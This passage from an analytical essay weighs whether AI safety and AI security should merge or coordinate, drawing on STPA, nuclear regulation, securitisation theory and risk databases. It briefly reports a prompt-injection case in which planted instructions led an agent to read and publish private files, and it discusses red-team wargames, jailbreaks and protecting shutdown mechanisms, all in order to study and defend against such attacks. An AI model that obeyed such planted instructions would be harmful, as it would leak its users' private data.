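But an analyst who thought only about accidents might have chosen a weaker remedy, such as rejecting any invoice number that the company has already paid. That would catch an invoice sent twice by mistake, but a forger could get past it by using a new number. Alice's checksum had the same weakness, since it detected noise but not forgery. A shared analysis therefore still needs someone who knows what attackers do, to find the deliberate causes and judge whether a remedy will work against them.

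STPA can also handle harms with no attacker, which gives a discipline led by safety an advantage over one led by security. *E-LENS* (2025), which uses STPA to examine the ethics of AI systems, includes loss of fairness among the losses stakeholders may want to prevent. The hospital with the biased diagnostic model could list worse care for some groups of patients as a loss and require a comparison between groups before doctors use the model. However, STPA doesn't specify which groups to compare or how large a difference is acceptable. The hospital needs other specialists for that, just as the payments company needs someone who understands fraud.

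### Applications to AI systems

Researchers have begun to use these methods on real and proposed AI systems. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals why in its email to the user's colleagues, even though no attacker is involved.

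Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to prevent this. They ask who has a stake in the agent, what those people value, and how the agent could cause them to lose it. The user values privacy, and the user's colleagues want to hear promptly about changes. Two rules follow from this. An email must leave out any private information its recipient should not see, and every attendee must get an email whenever an event changes. Software outside the agent would check these rules each time the agent tried to use a tool. It would block some actions, require others, allow harmless ones and ask the user about the rest. A common alternative is to have a second language model screen the agent's emails, which makes a leak less likely, but an attacker who keeps trying may need to succeed only once.

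Doshi and colleagues tested the rules in Alloy, a program that checks every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found ways for private data to escape when there were no rules, but it found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The same rules should also prevent some deliberate leaks. Doshi and colleagues mention a case on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in which planted instructions caused an agent to read private files and publish their contents.

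This is good evidence that one analysis can produce a defence against both accidents and attacks, although so far the defence is only a mathematical model. It also depends on labels that mark data as private or public. A company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that tools from an open market would need some further check. An outsider could mislabel a tool on purpose, and somebody would have to solve that ordinary security problem before the safety rules would work.

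A wargame at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute tested STPA-Sec more directly. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes an imagined swarm of drones guarding a military base's perimeter, with an AI agent that lets one person supervise them all. The blue team used STPA-Sec to predict attacks and choose defences. The red team used a modified version to plan attacks, with incomplete knowledge of the system.

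The red team proposed 21 attacks, 20 of them relevant to the blue team's system. The blue team had failed to anticipate 11 of the 21, and ten succeeded at least partly. Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks. It may, but no third team used ordinary security methods for comparison, so it is hard to say whether anticipating ten of 21 attacks is a good result. Defenders who have completed the analysis should still not assume that they have thought of most of what an attacker will try.

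The wargame also complicates the claim that attackers matter only at the last step. Both teams listed the same four losses, but the blue team put death and injury first and the loss of sensitive information last, while the red team put the loss of information first. The red team also identified a hazard the blue team had missed, that a drone might become uncontrollable, and identifying hazards is part of the first step. Thinking like an attacker can evidently improve the early part of the analysis as well as the list of causes.

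The safety side also helped the attackers. According to Walsh and colleagues, earlier research at the institute found that people who red-team generative AI tend to neglect the system around the model and fail to connect their attacks to real harm. In the wargame, starting from losses directed the red team towards attacks that would matter. A jailbreak that produces a rude poem may exploit the same weakness as one that empties a bank account, and a list of losses helps a company decide which to worry about.

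STPA has practical limits. It takes a lot of skilled work, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) identifies cost as the main obstacle to its wider use. One response is to have a language model do part of the analysis, but then someone must check the model. The paper applies STPA to such a tool. The results also depend on the analysts' judgement. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues applied STPA to the coding agents that AI companies use internally, and accepted that other analysts with the same sources could plausibly have found different hazards. A company whose analysts all come from safety engineering could follow every step and still miss hazards that a security specialist would have noticed.

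### Security under a safety framework

By Leveson's own standard, an inclusive definition of safety is worth adopting if it leads to better protection. The history of medical devices gives some reason to doubt that it does. The Quality System Regulations already required American manufacturers to manage the risks of their devices. A hacked pump can kill a patient, so in principle these rules could have covered security. But Qi and colleagues report that in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration had to issue separate guidance to make sure that manufacturers considered cybersecurity, and in 2022 Congress passed a law requiring them to do so. In their view, these measures were necessary because earlier risk assessments had left security out.

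A supporter of the umbrella could reply that the framework was not a fair test, because nobody had told manufacturers to include attacks in their analysis. In STPA-Sec, that instruction is part of the method. The 2014 guidance also came from the American regulator already responsible for the devices' safety, without the need for a separate security agency. The case is therefore stronger evidence against leaving security implicit than against putting safety specialists in charge. A safety framework can include security, but it has to do so explicitly. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) does this for newer devices by considering STPA-Sec alongside other tools for finding attacks on their machine learning components.

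AI developers seem to have made a similar omission. Qi and colleagues cite the word count from Meta's 2023 Llama report as an example of how discussions of safety can marginalise security, and add that reports of that period seldom discussed models' vulnerability to attack systematically. A word count is a crude measure, since a developer can describe a jailbreak at length without using the word "security". By 2025, however, OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing results of jailbreak and prompt-injection tests in the system cards for their new models. So developers can correct the omission while keeping "safety" as the main heading, although publishing a test result doesn't mean that the model withstood the attack.

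### Objections to a broad "AI safety"

Some of the resistance comes from people in security, who complain that AI safety researchers ignored AI security for years and now use the term to mean something else. People already in the field used it to mean the study of how outsiders can manipulate a model or extract data from it. Newcomers from AI safety often mean stopping a foreign government, usually China's, from stealing leading companies' models. The two problems need different remedies. Better network security might stop a thief from copying a model, but it won't stop a customer from tricking the same model into revealing private data. To fix that, the developer may have to retrain the model.

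If safety researchers controlled a merged field's budget, they might well favour the security problems they connect with catastrophe. Ordinary businesses that install insecure AI systems would then get less help. Supporters of the umbrella can reply that its definition doesn't require this, since Hendrycks and colleagues include both backdoors and the need to keep some models on secure computers. System safety engineers have a better answer, because in STPA the people who depend on a particular system decide which losses count. A company that uses an agent to pay its suppliers would list fraud, even if AI safety researchers thought it unimportant. But this answer defends a shared engineering method, and does little to reassure a security researcher who has to apply to a committee of safety researchers for grants.

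Other critics work in AI safety and think the term has become too broad. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, reported that Yudkowsky wanted one name for stopping AI from killing everyone and another for making banks' AI systems lend fairly. Yudkowsky argued that it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. He also suspected that some researchers on bias were broadening the term to undermine work on extinction. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wanted people to be more precise and to say "deepfakes" when they meant deepfakes.

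Albergotti agreed with them and compared AI safety with safety at work. The American agency that protects workers from physical harm does not cut carbon emissions or retrain people who lose their jobs, and he doubted that any one agency could do all of this. He also feared that political arguments about diversity in AI-generated images would damage efforts to prevent AI-assisted weapons.

Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that AI safety had always been broad. She said that academic researchers and technology companies' trust and safety teams did the founding work, and that the British government later tried to narrow the term to technical issues with advanced systems. This conflicts with Albergotti's history, in which a small group worried about catastrophe was largely alone in using the term for most of a decade. Both could be right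 about different groups of people, and neither history settles how anyone should use the term now.

Yudkowsky's complaint was about bias, and he has argued at length that people who work on AI safety need the security mindset, so he does not clearly oppose including security. But his principle, that different problems need different thinking, applies to security too. The payments example partly supports this principle. The duplicate invoice and the forged one shared three steps of analysis and a remedy, but seeing why the cheaper remedy would fail required knowledge of forgers.

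A further objection is that calling a problem "AI safety" can suggest the wrong solution. AI may make it easier to create a dangerous virus, but the world was badly prepared for pandemics before chatbots existed. If people treat the danger as an AI safety problem, they may try to solve it by aligning models, when better preparation for pandemics would help against natural outbreaks too. System safety engineers could answer that their method has never been limited to the model, and that an analyst can include laboratories and hospitals in the control structure. But it is hard to decide how much to include. Carlucci and colleagues confined their analysis to losses that an AI developer would suffer, because they thought including society's losses would make it too diffuse to produce usable requirements.

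## The case for two disciplines that coordinate

The payments company could block a supplier's accidental duplicate invoice by rejecting any invoice number it had already paid, but a forger would use a new number. Supporters of two disciplines think such cases are common. They believe safety and security specialists judge the same fix differently because they are trying to reduce different quantities, and that a merged field would probably favour one and neglect the other.

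This argument draws mostly on Qi and colleagues and Lin and colleagues, though neither group opposes joint work. Qi and colleagues warn that people who conflate safety with security may neglect one of them. Lin and colleagues argue that a clear boundary helps funders and governments match their money and rules to the kind of risk. For example, safety rules might emphasise testing before release, while security rules might require cybersecurity standards and incident response plans. The claim that a merger would weaken one side is slightly stronger than what either paper says, and it depends mainly on a difference in method between the two fields.

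### Average loss and worst-case loss

Let L(*d*, *x*) be the harm that results when a system with design *d* receives the input *x*. Safety work on accidents often treats ordinary use as a series of random draws from a fairly stable distribution of inputs, P. It looks for the design with the smallest average harm:

minimise over *d*: E[L(*d*, *x*)], with *x* drawn from P

E stands for the expected value, an average that counts each input according to how often it occurs. An attacker doesn't draw inputs at random. If A is the set of inputs that the attacker can produce, security work looks for the design with the least bad worst case:

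minimise over *d*: max L(*d*, *a*), over every *a* in A

P does not appear in the second formula, so it makes no difference how rare an input is in ordinary use.

Suppose a company's chatbot is used ten million times a day and reveals another customer's details once in every million uses, or ten times a day. The company adds a filter that blocks 999 of every 1,000 inputs that cause these leaks. If customers stumble on all these inputs equally often, the filter reduces the leaks to one every hundred days. If a leak counts as a loss of 1 and anything else as 0, the expected loss per use falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹. But the worst-case loss is still 1, because an attacker who knows an input that the filter misses will succeed every time.

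An attacker who doesn't know an input that works has to search for one. If the attacker has a list of 1,000 inputs that used to work, and one still does, finding it by trying them in random order takes about 500 attempts on average. That might discourage someone typing by hand, but a program could do it quickly, and the attacker could then post the working input online. If one use in 100,000 came from somebody who had copied it, the chatbot would leak 100 times a day, ten times the original rate of accidents. The company's estimate of one leak every hundred days would be wrong because P had changed. Qi and colleagues give this as a reason why past data are less useful for predicting attacks than accidents.

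The numbers in this example are invented, but researchers have found a similar gap in an experiment. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier work with an artificial dataset in which an adversary could reliably find errors even in a classifier that misclassified fewer than one in 100 million test inputs. Nobody had shown that the same close relationship between average error and vulnerability holds for real images.

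A company that thinks only about attackers may discard the filter, and its customers will suffer ten leaks a day. Security researchers are prone to this mistake because they usually consider a defence discredited once one attack defeats it. Qi and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, who found that a defence that attackers had already beaten still made image classifiers much better at handling everyday image corruption.

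A company that thinks only about accidents may see a thousandfold improvement and trust the filter to stop thieves. Qi and colleagues find this mistake in policy on watermarks, hidden marks that identify text or images as AI-generated. Watermarks are useful when nobody is trying to remove them, but an attacker with enough information about the system can produce a version of any watermarked document that has the same meaning and no watermark. Legislators sometimes write rules that suit honest use and expect them to deal with deliberate deception too.

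One person can understand both formulas and combine them. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with part of their paper and argued that developers should estimate how often an attacker will be present. Let *q* be the share of inputs that come from attackers. If a defence loses *c* points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains *g* points on attacks, it is worth having when *qg* > (1 − *q*)*c*. A defence that loses one point and gains nine is worth having if attackers send more than 10% of the inputs. In a real comparison Goodfellow cites, one defence was better than none only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time, and another was never the best choice.

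This weakens the argument that the mathematics requires two disciplines, because a single calculation can cover both accidents and attacks. But *q* is hard to estimate, partly because it depends on the defence. Attackers may give up when a system is difficult to beat, or arrive in large numbers after somebody posts a working input. The calculation also requires knowing how customers use the system and what attackers can do, and often no one person knows both.

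### Defences against imaginary attackers

Researchers can use security's formula without knowing much about security. By 2018, machine learning researchers had proposed dozens of defences against slightly altered images that fool classifiers. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers that assumed roughly the same game, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only within a small limit. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make unnoticeable changes, and found no convincing example. People who pirate a televised boxing match, for instance, can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers will tolerate visible changes.

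The most common justification for research on adversarial examples was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that a vandal could more easily knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs even if nobody attacks them. Ordinary safety engineering would therefore have defended against these attacks better than the specialised research.

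Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best available defence for a standard collection of handwritten digits. The defence had survived many attacks within the agreed limit, but it failed every time when they ignored the limit and altered the background, leaving the digits readable. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also defeated it, after a median of six attempts. Nicholas Carlini and two other researchers had shown that, even within the agreed limit, 18 proposed defences were weaker than their inventors had reported.

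The paper's main recommendation was to begin with a realistic account of the attacker, preferably based on attacks already made on a real system. One example was a spam filter designed to recognise deliberate misspellings, which spammers were then using to get past other filters. The filter still made mistakes, but it dealt with a real attack.

Later events mostly supported this criticism, since the research never produced a lasting defence and people who jailbreak chatbots don't have to keep their changes small.

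This history supports the claim that security expertise is distinct, because researchers who adopted worst-case mathematics without that expertise spent years defending against attackers who probably didn't exist. Others had long studied real attacks on spam filters and malware detectors, but the newer work developed with little connection to theirs. The history therefore also shows the harm in keeping specialists apart, which is why supporters of two disciplines want the two to coordinate.

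### Expertise, funding and liability

According to Qi and colleagues, safety researchers often need to understand the people and institutions around a system, while security specialists sometimes pay less attention to the harm that would follow if its protections failed. At the hospital with the biased diagnostic model, one specialist would need to know how illness and treatment vary between groups of patients, and another would need to know how thieves get into databases. Some people could learn both jobs, but most would learn each less thoroughly than if they had specialized.

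Separate funding can protect a field from a larger neighbour. The American funders described earlier each paid for one kind of work, so neither kind had to compete with the other for grants. But a project on both accidents and attacks may not fit either programme. A researcher who wanted to compare how the filter performed against customers and thieves might have had to leave out the thieves to qualify for National Science Foundation money.

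Liability law is another reason to distinguish accidents from attacks. Qi and colleagues explained in 2024 that in the United States, a company that released a model with no safeguards could be liable if the model failed and harmed someone. If the company had followed best practice and a user had deliberately bypassed the safeguards, a court might decide that the user had broken the causal link between the company and the harm. The company could also argue that there was no settled good practice against such attacks. They described liability for AI as murky, so this is a guess about what courts would do.

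If developers are less liable for attacks than for accidents, a developer facing a lawsuit has a reason to describe an accident as an attack. Someone must be able to check that description, and investigators trained to treat every failure alike might not collect the necessary evidence. This is a reason to keep the distinction between accidents and attacks, but a weaker reason to have separate disciplines. Pathologists, for example, can help courts distinguish murders from accidents, and they belong to a single profession.

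### Nuclear power

The nuclear industry has had separate safety and security regimes for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy, works on both. Two of its advisory groups reviewed the arrangement in *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety* (2023). After the Chernobyl accident, countries adopted four safety conventions between 1986 and 1997. The security treaties first aimed to protect nuclear material from theft, and countries strengthened them in 2005 as concern about terrorism grew. Unlike the safety conventions, the security treaties require governments to criminalize certain acts.

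The two regimes also differ in how they define what a plant must withstand. For safety, the plant's operator works out a "design basis accident", which the regulator reviews. The operator must show that this accident would not cause an unacceptable release of radiation. For security, the government defines a "design basis threat", which describes the attackers the plant must be ready for, including their number, weapons and any help from employees. If a stronger force attacks, the state may have to send its own forces.

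The design basis threat makes worst-case reasoning manageable by limiting the set A. No plant could withstand every possible attacker, so without a limit every design would fail. AI developers need a limit for the same reason, and choosing one requires knowledge of real attackers. Gilmer and colleagues found that research on altered images lacked this knowledge.

A country can keep safety and security as distinct disciplines, with separate regimes, and still give both to one regulator. Canada, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States each have one regulator for both nuclear safety and nuclear security, while Australia and France have two.

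The IAEA's advisers concluded that separate safety and security cultures had been "necessary and useful" when nuclear security needed strengthening, but they now wanted an integrated culture, one glossary instead of two, and probably a common process for writing standards. A task force had suggested in 2009 that the IAEA eventually merge its safety standards with its security guidance, but the IAEA had not done so 14 years later. The advisers thought merging even the basic principles would not be simple, because the security document sets out what a government's security arrangements must contain, and the IAEA would need to keep that material somewhere. According to WNTI, a nuclear transport industry body, members of the IAEA's security guidance committee agreed at another meeting to keep "separate but coordinated" frameworks.

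Both sides can cite this as evidence. It suggests that a less developed field may benefit from its own staff and standards for a time, and that people who have worked under separate regimes eventually want them closer together. But the advisers did not compare accident or theft rates under different arrangements, so their conclusions rest on experience and judgement.

### What coordination requires

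The specialists first have to agree on where their work meets, at what the IAEA's advisers call interfaces. One example is the list of equipment at a nuclear plant that a saboteur could damage to cause a dangerous release of radiation. Safety specialists can identify the equipment because they know what happens when it fails. Security specialists then decide how to protect it against the attackers in the design basis threat. An AI system's emergency shutdown is another natural interface because, as Lin and colleagues point out, shutdown mechanisms need protection from attackers. Safety staff would specify when the shutdown must work, and security staff would consider how somebody might disable it or deliberately trigger it.

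Both groups should also review important changes, because a repair can cause new problems. Lin and colleagues describe a cycle in which an attacker exploits a known flaw in a model, the developer patches it, and the patch creates a different weakness. A joint review gives each group a chance to notice what the other's repair would break.

Exercises can reveal problems that a review on paper would miss. The IAEA's *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010) suggests an exercise in which intruders enter a plant and try to cause an accident. The intrusion begins as a security problem and soon becomes a safety problem too, so safety and security staff have to check that neither group is making the other's job harder. Participants at an IAEA meeting also suggested combined training for the two groups, World Nuclear News reported in *INSAG highlights links between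 safety and security*.

Some disagreements will remain, so there has to be a rule for settling them. For example, a barrier that delays an intruder may also delay the fire brigade. In 2010 the IAEA advised that a single management structure at each plant should have ultimate responsibility for both safety and security. If a country has two regulators, they need a formal way to consult each other. Security forces should normally consult the plant's operator before acting on the site, and the plant should identify in advance any situations that would leave no time for this. Dominique Delattre of the IAEA has said that coordination is "even more important" in countries where several national bodies are involved in security.

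An AI company could follow the same advice by naming one person to decide whether to shut down a misbehaving agent, and writing down what staff may do until they reach that person. This would merge the management of safety and security, but specialists in each could keep their own training and methods.

### Whether coordination can keep up with AI agents

A critic could reply that AI agents are blurring the line between safety and security faster than two disciplines can coordinate. The agents could do a lot more damage if, before responding to a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, the two groups of specialists had to agree on whether it was a malfunction or an attack. The nuclear example isn't encouraging either, since AI companies can't wait 14 years for a committee to reform its standards.

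This is a good objection to slow committees, but staff don't need to classify an incident before responding. The IAEA advisers note that people at a nuclear plant may not know at first whether an emergency is an accident or an attack, but must respond anyway. An AI company can likewise stop an agent, cut off its access and save its records before anyone knows why it misbehaved. Finding the cause takes longer. One specialist might look for instructions planted by an attacker while another looks for an explanation in the agent's training. They would need different skills even if they belonged to one discipline.

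Agents are a more serious problem for the division between average and worst-case loss. A fault that appears once in a million random attempts may never affect an individual user. But an agent that made a million random attempts at a task would have about a 63% chance of triggering it, and an agent that learned from its failures might find it much sooner. The people responsible for the agent's safety would then have to consider the worst inputs it could find, even with no human attacker. They would still need averages for its ordinary mistakes, such as misreading an invoice. But as more of their work involves systems that search this way, it will look more like security work, and the case for two disciplines will weaken.

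## The case that a security framing neglects harms without an attacker

Nobody attacked the hospital whose diagnostic model serves some of its patients badly. Critics of recent AI policy worry that governments and companies will neglect problems like this one if they come to see AI mainly as a security matter. Their argument has four steps:

1. Security specialists begin by asking who the attacker is.
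2. Many of the harms that AI causes have no attacker. Accidents, misalignment and discrimination are examples, and so are over-reliance on AI and a gradual loss of trust in what people read.
3. Money, staff and reporting duties go to the problems that fit the specialists' question.
4. So nobody takes responsibility for the other harms.

The first two steps of the argument are about definitions, and the last two are about institutions. The claims about definitions could be true without anyone neglecting harms that have no attacker. A town's detectives look for culprits, and most house fires have none, but the town doesn't neglect fires if it also has a fire brigade. The critics therefore need evidence about how institutions behave as well as about what "security" means.

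In this argument, "security" usually means national security, the protection of a country from enemies and criminals, including those who use AI as a weapon. This is broader than protecting an AI system from attack, but specialists in both fields tend to look for an attacker, so the argument could apply to either.

### Securitisation

In political science, the theory of securitisation describes how an issue becomes a security issue. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Someone with authority tells an audience that a threat endangers the survival of something they value, such as their country. If the audience agrees, it will accept measures that it would normally reject, such as secrecy or the suspension of ordinary procedures. The process depends on persuading the audience, whether or not the threat is real.

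Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to the United States. They mention that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence. They analysed 25 texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the press, labelling passages by theme and counting the labels.

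They found two ways of presenting AI as a security issue. Threat-based texts name an adversary and call for urgent, exceptional action, while risk-based texts describe dangers that often have no adversary and propose managing them through continuing regulation. The 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was threat-based and mentioned China 696 times. About 11% of the labels assigned to it concerned militarisation and 3% concerned regulation. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was mostly risk-based, with about 2% of its labels concerning militarisation and 20% concerning regulation. Across all 25 texts, the themes of regulation and risk appeared together 66 times, while regulation and adversaries appeared together once.

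This weakens the claim that security always begins with an attacker. The executive order presented AI as a national security concern, but it mostly proposed the kind of regulation that can also deal with malfunctions. The critics' argument applies much better to threat-based security. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that threat-based framing can direct resources to strategic interests at the expense of a government's other priorities, but they counted words in a small set of texts, which can't show where any money went. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the European Union and China, finds a similar gap in securitisation theory, which explains why AI reached the security agenda but offers little insight into what institutions then do about the threat.

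Using the word "safety" doesn't prevent securitisation. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the statement as threat-based, with humanity rather than the nation as the thing to protect. A government that took its priorities from that statement might also pay little attention to biased medical software. Some of the neglect that critics blame on a security framing could therefore come from a focus on catastrophe, which many AI safety researchers share.

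### What the critics fear

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Several critics responded immediately, but their concerns differed.

The government had said that the renamed institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, warned that this could leave a whole range of harms unaddressed. He said it was unclear whether the government had another plan for them. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and thought that inaction could turn the public against the technology.

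Birtwistle could hold the government to a promise Rishi Sunak made as prime minister in 2023, that the institute would explore all the risks of AI, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. In 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, insisted that the institute's work wouldn't change. That is hard to reconcile with dropping bias from its remit, unless the institute was already doing little about bias.

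The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) was more concerned about malfunctions. The center, an American advocacy group, thought people could reasonably disagree about how much effort to spend on preventing bias. But it noted that the institute's new priorities, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, all had a clear perpetrator. An AI system that controls a water supply or an electricity grid could fail disastrously without a perpetrator. The center compared focusing only on misuse to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane but not whether it is safe. This is a good reason to study both misuse and malfunctions, but the center was responding to an announcement made the same week, and the list of crimes in it is weak evidence that researchers have stopped studying malfunctions.

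Heidy Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, had a different concern. The renamed institute was going to work with the British defence ministry's science laboratory, and Khlaaf welcomed signs that it might investigate the risks of military AI. She feared, however, that it would take responsibility for these risks but give the systems only "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security, so that they would be approved before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from the institute's partnerships with industry.

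Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that putting security threats ahead of safety hazards will make national security failures worse, because threats and hazards interact. For instance, armed forces that build on a commercial AI model take on the weaknesses of everything that went into making it. Their targeting could then be inaccurate, either because an attacker tampered with the model or because it failed by itself.

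They also describe thorough scrutiny in older industries. Engineers start with a limit on acceptable risk, which ought to come from public deliberation, and then collect evidence that a system meets the limit in a particular use. At the strictest of four standard levels, a protective system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and at the least strict, once in ten. AI developers instead claim, for example, that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a number or defining the terms.

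But Khlaaf and Myers West mostly criticise AI safety. They blame AI companies and "AI safety" organisations for borrowing the vocabulary of safety engineering without its standards. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) makes a related criticism, using a version of securitisation theory that studies routine work rather than speeches. It argues that existing tools for aligning and testing models cannot support the guarantees developers give, and that developers rely on routine practices to cover the gap. Restoring "Safety" to the name of the UK's AI Security Institute would address neither criticism.

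### How many AI risks have an attacker

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is the best available measure of how many AI harms lack an attacker. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere update this database by collecting documents that classify AI risks, extracting each risk, and recording whether the document presents it as intentional. The March 2026 edition contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Of those with enough detail to classify, 35% were presented as intentional, 35% as unintentional, and 30% without a clearly specified intent.

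It would be a mistake to read the 35% of intentional risks as the share that involve an attacker. Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. A company that replaces its staff with AI expects them to lose their jobs, but it hasn't attacked anyone. The database also records whether a human or an AI system causes each risk, which helps to narrow things down:

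| Cause | Intentional | Unintentional | Not specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 9% | 5% |
| AI system | 8% | 20% | 12% |
| Interaction of the two, or unclear | 2% | 4% | 12% |

These figures combine several published categories. They add up to only 95% because of rounding and because the researchers omit figures for categories below 2%.

Most attacks by humans should be among the 23% of risks that humans cause intentionally, though that group may also include job automation by employers. Some attacks will also be among the risks with unspecified intent, such as the risk that outside tools connected to a language model are untrustworthy, which could result from sabotage or bad workmanship. A few of the unintentional risks, such as coding errors that leave a model vulnerable, matter partly because an attacker might exploit them. Even so, the critics are right that many of the risks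 in these documents have no attacker, probably well over a third. The proportion depends partly on whether an AI system that intentionally causes harm counts as an attacker.

The researchers also sort the risks by subject, with similar results. Malicious use of AI accounts for 16% of the risks, and weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them account for another 7%. Discrimination and toxic content make up 14%, over-reliance and unsafe use make up 4%, and about 1% of the risks involve damage to people's shared sense of what is true.

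None of these percentages measures how much harm AI does. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk is, so a chatbot's rude reply and a pandemic each count as one entry. A risk also counts more than once if several documents mention it or if one document splits it into several. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), nine documents added in April 2025 contributed about 600 risks, while nine added that December contributed about 200, though the first nine are unlikely to have found three times as many dangers. Slattery and colleagues also left out documents about a single kind of risk, so a large specialist literature on bias would barely affect the totals.

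Unequal performance across groups, the hospital's problem, makes up about 1% of the risks in the database and appears in 16% of the documents. That doesn't mean it deserves 1% of a regulator's budget, because the counts show only which problems people include when they try to list the risks of AI in general. Of the 74 documents, 65 include intentional risks and 64 include unintentional ones. An institution that dealt only with attackers would therefore ignore much of what people include in such lists. The counts can't show whether another institution would deal with the rest.

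### Reporting incidents when nobody attacked

Reporting rules show more concretely how starting with the attacker could affect institutions. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mainly wealthy countries, has a common framework for reporting AI incidents, and international standards bodies are considering building on it. The article *When it comes to AI incidents*, which appears on the OECD's AI website but gives its authors' own views, argues that security reporting is a poor fit for many AI incidents.

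Security specialists want detailed records of how an attack worked, but the article warns that demanding such records after an accident can obscure the facts that matter. It compares AI products to lettuce, because a contaminated leaf can kill someone even if nobody attacked the food supply. In one of its real examples, a traffic camera misread the writing on a pedestrian's shirt as a licence plate, which led British officials to fine someone else. A form designed for attacks might have spaces for the attacker's method and the weakness exploited, which an official would have to leave blank, but no space for who paid the fine or whether they got the money back.

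Yet the authors are at least as worried about the opposite problem. They think the OECD's framework collects too little information about attacks, which could stop security specialists from adopting it. They give the example of facial recognition software that fails to recognise some people as human. If the software works badly for people with certain features, investigators need to know whom it harmed. If burglars can alter their faces to become invisible to a home security camera, investigators also need to know how easy the trick is, how many people know about it, and whether other cameras use the same components. They may have to keep some of this secret until the manufacturer fixes the fault.

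The article suggests two remedies. The framework could have extra sections that people complete only for security incidents, or security staff could run a parallel process that uses the same basic information. Either option would need a clear route between the two kinds of report, because people often don't know at first whether an incident has exposed a weakness that attackers could use.

The article doesn't count any reports that went wrong, so its argument rests on experience of writing standards. But it plausibly explains how a harm could disappear from official records because it didn't fit the form. It also suggests an inexpensive solution, which is to ask everyone what harm occurred and ask about attackers only where relevant. One institution could easily run such a system, so the article supports asking different questions about different incidents much more strongly than it supports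 separate institutions.

### Replies to the critics

Supporters of a security framing can argue that a narrow job is easier to do well. Experts interviewed for Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* agreed on what AI security means but defined AI safety in several ways. An institute with a clear list of threats knows whom to hire and can tell whether its tests are improving. Its work may also help people it was not meant to protect. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that fears a biological attack and makes developers limit what their models can do in biology, which makes other countries safer too. None of this answers Khlaaf, however, because an institute can still examine a short list of threats superficially.

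Supporters can also repeat Yudkowsky and Albergotti's complaint that "safety" has become too broad. Some critics partly agree. The Center for AI Policy notes that some people had stretched the term to include emotional harm, a highly partisan issue in the United States. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, told Axios he worried that people would come to see AI safety as censorship. If they do, officials might protect useful work by giving it a less controversial name.

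Khlaaf and Myers West agree that AI researchers use "safety" in too many ways, but they conclude that the word should regain its older meaning, which covers accidents. They argue that its loose use in AI made it easier for politicians to dismiss. In 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, said that building things, including reliable power plants, would win the AI future and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that engineers developed safety methods partly to make power plants reliable.

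The complaint about breadth is a reason to give an institute a shorter list of problems, but the list doesn't have to consist of attacks. "Failures of AI systems that control electricity grids" would also be a narrow remit, and a government could test progress on it just as easily. Limiting an institute to attacks would need a further reason, such as that attacks are more dangerous than accidents or that other bodies are already preventing the accidents.

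These harms can also lose support without a security framing. In June 2025 the American government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that doesn't mention security. Paulo Carvao (2025), in an opinion article for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw this as a move away from long-term risks and public accountability and towards speed and competitiveness. If he is right, enthusiasm for economic growth can be enough to make a government neglect accidents and bias.

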